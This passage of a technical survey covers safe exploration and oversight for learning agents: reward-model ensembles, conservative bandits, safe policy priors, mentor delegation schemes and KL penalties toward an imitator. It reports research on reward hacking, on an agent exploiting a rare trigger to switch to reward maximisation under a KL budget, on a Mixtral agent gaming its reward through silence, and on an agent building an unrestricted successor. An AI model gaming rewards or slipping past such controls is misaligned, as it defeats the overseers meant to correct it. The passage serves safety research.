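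A common remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score for each response. The undetermined constant is a problem here too, because each model may have a different one. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at −6 and −5. The lowest scores are −6 for A and −5 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding 20 to the second model's scores doesn't change its predictions about people's choices, but the lowest scores become 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher.

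*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) avoids this by shifting each model's scores before taking the minimum. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the change in a response's probability during training acts as its reward. The method trains several such models on different parts of the data, then subtracts each model's average score for responses to the same prompt in the rest of the data from that model's scores. A response with a shifted score of zero is as good as the typical response in the data, according to that model. The final policy maximises the lowest shifted score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

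Developers don't have to use the strict minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the usual options:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is the "soft minimum" from the discussion of Taylor's rule, but β now works in the opposite direction. If three models score a response at 4, 4 and −2, a very large β gives the mean, 2, and a β near zero gives the minimum, −2. At β = 10 the result is 1.58. Another common rule, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, approximates the same formula and gives 1.6.

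Even the strict minimum protects people only if at least one model gives a bad response a low score. If five models each overrate a bad response 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five overrate it about once in 400 times. If they always err together, all five overrate it 30 per cent of the time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which disagreement within an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to actual error. Choosing new comparisons by that disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attribute this partly to building every member from the same language model. Another study, cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". When all the models overrate the same response,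 the true reward lies outside the formula's set, and no disagreement makes the agent fall back on the reference policy.

### Learning when to be cautious

The methods so far give the agent its reference policy. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) examine whether an agent can discover a safe option for itself. Their agent receives rewards while it trains in a familiar environment, then has to act in an unfamiliar one without further feedback.

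In the first task, the agent sees handwritten digits and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, but the agent isn't told this. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing and letters.

The agent trains 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. Their predictions are similar for digits but may differ for a shoe. Suppose three of them predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for calling the shoe a 5. The average is 0.33, so an agent that uses the average guesses 5, while one that uses the lowest prediction asks for help. The 2021 version of *Learning to Be Cautious* explains that the networks should make similar predictions for the eleventh action, asking for help, because training usually favours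 small weights, so each network learns to predict that action's constant reward whatever the picture shows.

The agent chooses its policy using the "k-of-N" method. In each round it draws N of the networks, finds the k networks under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy's average reward under those k. With k = N, the agent optimizes average reward across all the networks drawn. With k = 1 and N = 20, the method is close to the minimax rule, and if only one network in a hundred predicts a danger, at least one network predicting it is drawn in about 18 per cent of rounds.

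When it planned for each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the letters, respectively 46 and 69 times as often as an ordinary agent. It asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent of the familiar digits. The letters it tried to name were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". When it had to choose one policy for the whole collection, it asked for help with only 29 per cent of the clothing pictures, because the worst network for the whole collection isn't the worst for every picture. The same difference arose between whole routes and single steps in Inverse Reward Design.

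Other tasks had no fixed safe action. In one, naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if correct but a larger penalty if wrong, and the cautious agents shifted towards lower digits when they saw clothing. In another, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked often when the signal was on and never when it was off.

The last task was a driving game on a small grid. The car earned points for distance and lost them for leaving the road or hitting obstacles, losing more points for faster collisions. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the researchers put obstacles on the road, ordinary agents continued at nearly full speed, since nothing in training had shown them that hitting one there was bad. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks had generalised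 from collisions beside the road.

The researchers prove that their method converges to the best policy by the k-of-N standard, provided the agent knows how its actions affect the environment. They don't prove that this policy is safe under the true reward. The agent receives numerical rewards, which leave no undetermined constant, so it doesn't subtract a reference. It falls back on whatever all its networks rate as acceptable, so it will take a risky action if they all wrongly rate that action as acceptable.

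The agent also has to learn enough to have a fallback. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1 per cent of the digits, making the agent more risk-averse no longer made it ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help, the eleventh action, always gives about the same reward. With 10 per cent of the digits, risk aversion increased requests for help even more than it did with all of them. An agent with a built-in reference policy would instead stay closest to that policy when it had the least data.

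## What exploration costs under a baseline constraint

An agent that stays close to its reference policy when it has little data can get stuck there, because it avoids actions it has no data on and so never collects that data. The household robot can watch its owner at no risk, but it can see how she reacts to an empty study only by emptying the study, and this kind of experiment can break the safety guarantee.

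### Saving up for a trial

The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions and receives a random reward. It doesn't see the rewards the other actions would have given. Its regret after n rounds is the expected total reward from always taking the best action, minus the expected total reward from the actions it took. If regret grows more slowly than n, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which means the agent is learning.

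Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a constraint. Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. If the current website, the baseline, has an expected reward of μ₀ per round, and the action in round s has an expected reward of μ(s), the agent must satisfy

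$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t$$

where α is the fraction that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the agent's budget.

Suppose the baseline yields a reward of 0.5 per round, α is 0.1, and an untried action might yield 0. The agent must average at least 0.45, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to its budget and a trial that yields 0 uses up 0.45. The agent can therefore first try the action after nine baseline rounds. In general, it must wait (1 − α)/α rounds, which is 99 for α = 0.01 and one for α = 0.5. If it knew the untried action yielded at least 0.3, a trial would use up at most 0.15, and three baseline rounds would be enough.

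At α = 0, a baseline round adds nothing to the budget, so an agent that starts with only the baseline can never try an action that might earn less. It can learn only from evidence it gets without giving up reward. Wu and colleagues note that if an agent could see the reward every action would have earned, it could keep its loss against the baseline below a constant with almost no increase in regret. A baseline that varies its actions can also supply such evidence. An agent that copied the careless cleaner, who throws papers out half the time, would see the results of both throwing them out and leaving them, and would do no worse than the cleaner. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, when the baseline gives every action a positive probability, an agent that sees only its own rewards can keep its expected loss against the baseline below a constant while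 it learns.

Under Taylor's status quo baseline, a percentage gives the agent no allowance whatever α is, because every candidate utility function scores shutdown at zero and 90 per cent of zero is still zero. The designer has to state the allowance in units of utility instead. *SHPRR* (2026) does this with a fixed budget B that limits the agent's total shortfall against the baseline after every trial. With B = 60, the robot could throw out three piles of papers that its owner needed, at 20 units each.

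### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' algorithm builds on a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB). UCB keeps an average reward for each action, with a margin of error that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. It always takes the action with the highest upper bound (the average plus the margin), because that action is either good or rarely tried.

Conservative UCB checks the budget first. If J is the action that UCB proposes in round t, and λ(a) is the current lower bound for action a, the agent computes

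$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lambda(a_s) + \lambda(J) - (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t$$

where a_s is the action it took in round s. It takes J if ξ is zero or more, and the baseline otherwise. The margins are wide enough that they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and the constraint then holds in every round. This is a high-probability guarantee. By making δ very small and tightening α slightly, Wu and colleagues also get a version that holds in expectation.

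Because the agent uses lower bounds, it needs many trials before it can rely on a good action. With four alternatives, δ = 0.01 and the simplest margin that Wu and colleagues propose, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials still has a lower bound of 0.37. The trials have probably earned more than the baseline would have, but the agent counts each one as 0.08 short of the required 0.45. It needs about 1,600 baseline rounds to make up the total shortfall.

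With K alternatives to the baseline and n rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} \;+\; \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is what UCB pays without a constraint, and the second is what the constraint adds. Halving α doubles the second term, but over a long period the first term dominates. A cruder algorithm, BudgetFirst, takes the baseline until it has saved enough to cover everything UCB might lose, and then runs UCB freely. This multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. If an adversary chooses the alternatives' rewards, the added term in Wu and colleagues' bound grows with 1/(αμ₀)², and they don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

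No algorithm can do much better when the rewards are random. Wu and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, any algorithm that meets the constraint has an expected regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\; \frac{\sqrt{Kn}}{7.2}\right\}$$

for some set of rewards (the constants are rounded). With four alternatives, a baseline of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the constraint determines this bound only if α is below about 0.6 per cent. The bound applies even if the agent has to meet the constraint only in the last round, so checking it in every round doesn't make the worst case much worse.

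If α is very small, the agent can hardly explore. With α = 1/n, for example, it may lose no more than one round's baseline reward over all n rounds. The constraint does less harm if the baseline is nearly as good as the best action, because the agent then loses little while it plays the baseline to build up room to explore. In a simulation with a baseline of 0.5, one better action at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as UCB.

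### Learning about several actions at once

Conservative UCB learns about each action separately, so it loses more reward to exploration when there are more actions. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) consider actions that share features, such as advertisements with similar pictures. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, which may also describe the person who sees the advertisement. The agent doesn't know the weights θ, but by trying one action, it learns about every action with the same features.

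Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability. It proposes the action that could be best under some weights in the set, and takes it only if the constraint holds under all of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i + \phi_{\text{new}}\Big) + \sum_{i \notin S} r_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i$$

S is the set of earlier rounds in which the agent departed from the baseline. φ_i lists the features of the action it took in round i, φ_new lists the features of the proposed action, and r_i is the baseline's known reward. The second sum on the left covers only earlier rounds.

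This test is the same kind as Taylor's, but with possible weights in place of candidate utility functions. The agent looks for one set of weights under which its whole history looks bad, so a loss on one action can offset a gain on another under the same weights. Inverse Reward Design treated whole routes the same way. The agent's regret is the unconstrained method's regret plus an amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Data from the baseline help only with the features that the baseline uses. If a company has always advertised with photographs, it can't learn from its records how well drawings would do.

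Some researchers impose stricter constraints. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every action must yield at least (1 − α) times the reward the baseline would have yielded in that round. The agent can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad trial, so in the earlier example it could take only actions it already knew would yield at least 0.45. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the agent actually receives, so bad luck counts against it too. The paper recommends this for medicine and investment.

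### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, a bad trial is over when the round ends. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies agents whose actions also change their surroundings. An action may look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can no longer match the baseline's performance. Returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget, because the policy now starts from a state it would never have reached by itself. For example, if an agent lets a warehouse run empty, the shop loses sales for a while even after the agent returns to the usual ordering policy.

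The constraint is harder to define. Comparing long-run averages would ignore heavy early losses, and if actual rewards were compared, even the best policy could violate the constraint through bad luck. Garcelon and colleagues also reject the average over everything the algorithm might have done, because the agent sees only one run and can't estimate it. They use the expected reward of the sequence of policies the agent has actually followed, and require it to be at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state.

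The CUCRL2 algorithm estimates the lowest long-run average reward that each past policy could have had, given the data, and subtracts an allowance for the time the policy takes to settle down. Because it must check that a new policy is safe before following it for a whole episode, it lets each episode last at most one step longer than the previous one, which puts a known limit on the reward it could lose.

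A baseline constraint limits exploration more in reinforcement learning than in bandit problems. Over T steps, CUCRL2 may have to follow the baseline for on the order of √T steps, while for bandit algorithms that number hardly grows with T. If the environment resets after a fixed number of steps, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. Without resets, the proof assumes that every policy can reach any state from any other in finite expected time, which rules out permanent mistakes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration needs this assumption.

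CUCRL2 was tested on a simulated warehouse with room for six items, where the baseline ordering policy earned 0.565 a month on average and the best possible policy earned 0.603. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 met the constraint at every value of α tested, while the unconstrained version often broke it in the first 15,000 steps. In all these results, the constraint applies to the running total of reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies it to each episode instead, so a good episode can't make up for a bad one.

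### Switching to a safe policy in time

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep harm separate from reward. Their agent, SOOPER, tries to maximize reward while keeping its expected total cost, for instance from collisions, within a limit d in every episode.

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy (the prior policy) derived from a simulator or earlier data. The proof assumes that this policy respects the limit under every model the agent initially considers plausible. It also assumes that the true dynamics remain among the plausible models with high probability, that they change smoothly, and that random disturbances are normally distributed. In the main theory, the agent knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only how its actions affect its surroundings.

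Before each action a in state s, the agent checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s, a) < d$$

The first term is the cost so far, γ is the discount factor, and Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking this action now and following the prior policy afterwards. Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It may take an action with a forecast of 3, but if the forecast is 5, it switches to the prior policy. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, so unfamiliar actions trigger the switch earlier. As the agent gathers data, the penalty shrinks and it needs the prior policy less often.

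The agent does its riskier planning in simulation, using its learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the check would fail, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward it would have earned under the prior policy. It therefore learns to avoid switching to that policy when it can do better on its own. A bonus for uncertain actions encourages it to explore. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the average regret per episode tends to zero.

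In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER learn on the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks and performed at least as well as every other method that did so. The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which chose its actions 60 times a second and had to steer round three tyres to reach a goal. Across five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limit while learning and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. It also learned safely from a prior policy trained on only about ten minutes of driving data.

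In a further test, the choice of fallback affected how fast an agent learned. The researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. An agent that braked as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which fell back on a prior policy that could already reach the larger goal. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes.

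SOOPER's guarantee covers the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can exceed the limit. The method also assumes each episode begins with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one continuous run as an open problem.

### Paying for one large loss

A budget on totals lets an agent offset a loss with earlier gains. Boxing a pile of papers scores 3 on both "clear" and "keep", so after seven piles the household robot is 21 units ahead of shutdown on each candidate. It may then throw out the eighth pile as an experiment, even at α = 0, because a loss of 20 would still leave it 1 unit ahead on "keep". This plan passes Taylor's test only if the test is applied before the first pile. By the eighth, the first seven are part of O, so throwing the papers out scores −20 on "keep" compared with shutting down at once.

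The robot also has to know in advance how bad the trial could be. If the eighth pile might be worth 20,000 units to the owner, the robot would have to box 6,667 piles first. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every expected reward lies between 0 and 1.

An agent with no such knowledge can't avoid all harm. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) considers actions that each cause damage with some unknown probability. Its simplest algorithm discards an action the first time it causes damage. On average, the agent tries an action ten times before discarding it if the probability of damage is 0.1, and a thousand times if it is 0.001. The expected number of harmful trials is finite, but each harmful action has to cause damage once before the agent can identify it. If that damage could be permanent, the agent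 needs a limit on it beforehand or someone to ask.

### When the agent can't see its reward

All these agents observe a reward, cost or damage signal, but an agent unsure of its utility function may not. After throwing the papers out, the robot sees an empty study but can't see whether the result was worth 12 or −20. It has to infer this from the owner's reaction.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study a case between these two. In each round, the agent shows a person two items and learns only which one she prefers. As in RLHF, comparisons leave the overall level of utility unknown, so a lower bound on the total utility the agent has provided may never tighten. Deb and colleagues show that if an agent uses CLUCB's test unchanged, its regret can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if it knows the baseline's utilities exactly.

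They solve this by scoring each item by the probability that the person would prefer it to the best one available. The best item scores 0.5, and one a unit worse scores 0.27. The constraint requires the running total for the better item in each pair to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total. If the baseline is one unit worse than the best item and α is 0.1, the agent must average at least 0.24. Once the agent has established that the average utility of two new items is within one unit of the best, it can show them even with no budget saved, because the better of the two scores at least 0.25.

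When the budget is too low, the agent has to fall back on the baseline. It pairs the baseline with whichever promising item would be most informative, since comparing the baseline with itself would teach it nothing. The constraint counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe by this measure, and the agent keeps learning while it builds up its budget. Deb and colleagues prove that, for utilities that are weighted sums of features, the regret added by the constraint doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

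This doesn't give the agent a status quo baseline, because the best item scores 0.5 even if every item is harmful. A designer could make "do nothing" one of the items, and the person's choices would then show which of the others she considers an improvement. But counting just the better item makes sense only if she can ignore the worse one, as she can with a recommendation but not when the robot has to either keep the papers or throw them out.

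## Handing control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations

An agent with an exploration budget can risk a bad trial because it can earn back what it loses, but some losses are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 per step for as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it enters a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, because each action is ruinous in one of them.

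An agent that refuses to try anything new can also fail, since the untried action may be the good one. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including sequences that would destroy the agent.

Some performance guarantees hide this problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that some theorems compare the agent with a better policy only from the agent's current state onwards. An agent that has fallen into the trap performs perfectly by that measure, because no policy could earn anything there.

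An agent can get the evidence it lacks by handing control to a mentor and observing the result of the mentor's action, without having to risk the choice itself. The mentor has to know one safe action in each situation but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. This is easier than watching the agent and stepping in, because someone who would never cause a particular disaster by accident may still fail to see that the agent's plan leads to it.

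### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the minimax rule to models of the world instead of utility functions. At each step, their agent receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world-models that includes the true one, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β, a number that the designer sets. Its policy is

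$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

where 𝓜 with its indices is the set of retained models and h is the history so far. V is the expected future reward of policy π under model ν, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. A familiar route is worth 0.6 under all of them. A new shortcut is worth 0.9 under the first three and 0 under the last. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first three models and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.98, it keeps all four and takes the familiar route.

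A pessimistic agent doesn't explore, so it needs a rule for when to ask the mentor. At each step, it does the following:

1. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs.
2. Compute X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. Compute Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. Draw a positive random number Z, for example one between 0 and 2.
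5. Let the mentor choose the next action if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.6, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It therefore keeps deferring as long as it assigns some probability to the mentor knowing something much better, and each time it defers, it learns more about what the mentor's policy yields. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy at least matches the mentor's in the long run and the probability of deferring tends to zero. They don't give a rate for either result.

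Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can detect from the history and the latest action, within set limits on time and memory. It states that

$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The proof gives μ a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against the twin before E happens, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c_E of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always retains the twin. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else, or defers if every policy scores zero. (The true rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent doesn't defer for this reason forever.)

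The required β can be very close to 1. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and the twin has a thousandth of that, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period of mentor control, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

The theorem still allows the agent to behave differently from its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns one half. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing the choices would eventually become 99 per cent certain that the coin was biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the action that completes an event. If the agent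 is pessimistic enough, the choice that finally convinces the observer will very probably be the mentor's. In the same way, a mentor could complete a catastrophe that the agent had nearly brought about.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from an ordinary Bayesian agent by giving it a prior that allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. The household robot became cautious for the same reason when it could lose 100 units instead of 20 by discarding the papers.

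In the safety theorem, the prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate, and a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. At step t, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent follows these rules:

- If the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a longer period, of ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.
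- Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger a safety handover. Even if the agent expects the maximum reward otherwise, the average is 0.998 − 1.998 = −1. Since the true rewards are never negative, the agent gradually becomes confident that they will stay non-negative, and the expected number of safety handovers over its lifetime is finite.

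The agent uses the random mentor periods to learn what its mentors can do. These periods become rare, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a mentor would be in control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and 26 per cent around the billionth.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) over T steps, for any small positive ε. This limits how many times the agent's prospects fall noticeably short of the best mentor's, leaving aside mentors that it hardly ever samples. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, the kind of measure that Plaut and colleagues criticise, so protection from traps has to come from the safety theorem. The constants are also very large. One term of the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). For L = 999, this term exceeds the largest possible sum until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps,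 so the bound gives no information before then, though the agent may do much better than the bound.

The safety theorem states that if

$$L \;\ge\; 2^{K(E) + C}$$

then the agent's own optimising policy never triggers the event E until a mentor has triggered it. K(E) measures how simple the event is. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the record of actions, observations and rewards, including the latest action, and always gives a correct yes or no as to whether E has just happened. C is a constant that doesn't depend on E.

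The proof again uses twins. For an event E that has never happened, these are programs in the prior that match the environment until E occurs and then yield −L forever. Describing E adds about K(E) bits to a program, so the twins keep at least a 2^(−K(E)) share of the agent's beliefs, up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, that share lowers the expected value of any action that triggers E to −1 or below. The optimising policy acts only when it has an option worth more than −1, so it never picks such an action.

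Each extra bit in K(E) + C doubles the L that the designer needs. If K(E) + C is 20, L must be about a million, and if it is 300, L must be about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An event that is easy to describe in words may still take a long program to detect. A program that detects "the owner loses papers she needs", for example, would have to recognise papers in camera images and work out which ones she needs. The agent may still stop short of a complicated disaster if the path to it includes a simple event that has never happened, such as the robot leaving the house.

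The optimising policy gradually becomes less cautious about E after a mentor has triggered it. The policy can cause the nth occurrence only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L/2^(K(E)+C), where the logarithm is to base 2. If L is a thousand times its minimum of 2^(K(E)+C), a mentor must have caused each of the first 36 occurrences.

The theorem does not rule out several dangers. It assumes nothing about whether the mentors are safe, and a mentor who takes over inherits whatever situation the optimising policy has created. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without this restriction, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The restriction also applies to good events, so if the mentors could never achieve some simple but superhuman result, the agent can't be the first to achieve it. No computer can run the agent exactly, but Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks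 can approximate it. They have not yet tested the idea experimentally.

### Delegating and asking for help

Stronger assumptions about the world make it possible to design algorithms that a computer could run, at least in principle. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows the reward for each. The mentor must never enter a trap and have at least a small probability of taking the best long-run action.

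The agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and, for a while, follows the policy that is best under that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't discarded. Otherwise it delegates the step to the mentor. In the example with actions a and b, the agent delegates once, sees the mentor take a, and discards the hypothesis that a leads to the trap. A mentor who picks almost at random among safe actions can be good enough, because the agent works out which of them is best.

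If the agent plans about H steps ahead, where H = 1/(1 − γ), its total loss compared with the best possible policy is of order H^(3/4), and it delegates to the mentor on the order of H^(1/4) times. For H = 10,000, this gives a loss of 1,000 and 10 delegations, before multiplying by constants that grow faster than the number of hypotheses.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a finite list, because an agent in the real world may never meet exactly the same situation twice. Their agent never observes a reward, only what the mentor does when asked. They assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with any extra danger at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. If that distance is 0.02 and the constant of proportionality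 is 0.1, reusing the mentor's action lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide a line of possible situations into many short sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks on a shrinking fraction of steps has to guess in most sections. Over a long enough period it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were fatal. (Formally, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are random enough. Both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn.)

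Under that condition, the algorithm succeeds by combining two methods. The agent keeps a weighted vote among the policies the mentor might have, and adjusts the weights when it asks the mentor what to do, which it sometimes does at random. Before following the vote, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation, and asks if not. The vote makes mistakes rare, and any that remain are small because of the check. The total risk of catastrophe that the agent adds to the mentor's own tends to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

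The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to an agent that must also match the mentor's reward, in a world that never resets. They compare the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so the regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. Both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 requests if n is 1 and 530,000 if n is 10, so an agent with a detailed view of its surroundings could ask for help on more than half its steps. The agent also has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

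| Agent | Main assumptions | Performance | Use of the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world-model is in a countable set | At least matches the mentor in the long run, with no rate | Probability tends to zero, with no rate |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | The prior includes the true environment, and rewards are never negative | Regret of order T^(2/3+ε) against the best mentor, from the agent's current situation | Order T^(2/3) log T steps |
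| Kosoy | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; the mentor avoids traps | Regret of order H^(3/4) against the best policy | Order H^(1/4) steps |
| Plaut and colleagues | Local generalization; the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class | Regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) against the mentor | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) steps |

### Staying close to an imitator

A mentor's time is expensive, so a designer might train a model to imitate the mentor and then penalise the agent for acting differently from the imitator, much as developers do with language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail in unfamiliar situations.

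The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the imitator's. Suppose the mentor never takes a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent. The mentor's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the mentor, because the agent sometimes takes that action.

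A careful Bayesian imitator can't avoid such errors. Past behaviour may fit the theory that the mentor is always safe, but it is equally consistent with the theory that the mentor is safe until some event E first happens and then maximises reward by any means. If E and the reward function both have short descriptions, the imitator has to give the second theory a noticeable probability. An agent can then wait for such an event and switch to maximising reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator. The same kind of hypothesis that lets this agent misbehave makes a Golden Handcuffs agent hand control to its mentor.

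Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on that cost. The limit depends on the length of the descriptions, including one of a number derived from the imitator's own predictions, but not on how safe the mentor is. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. This takes extraordinarily long, because the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

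They also ran a small experiment in which an agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The original Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the imitator. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats can make a pattern of behaviour about 22,000 times as probable as under the imitator.

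The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a reward of 0.5 and mutual silence kept producing empty replies. The first few silent turns used most of the budget, and staying silent after that used little more of it. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model a better teacher than the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time.

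This supports the claim that an agent can use its budget to switch to simple behaviour that the imitator doesn't rule out. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is a simple policy for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

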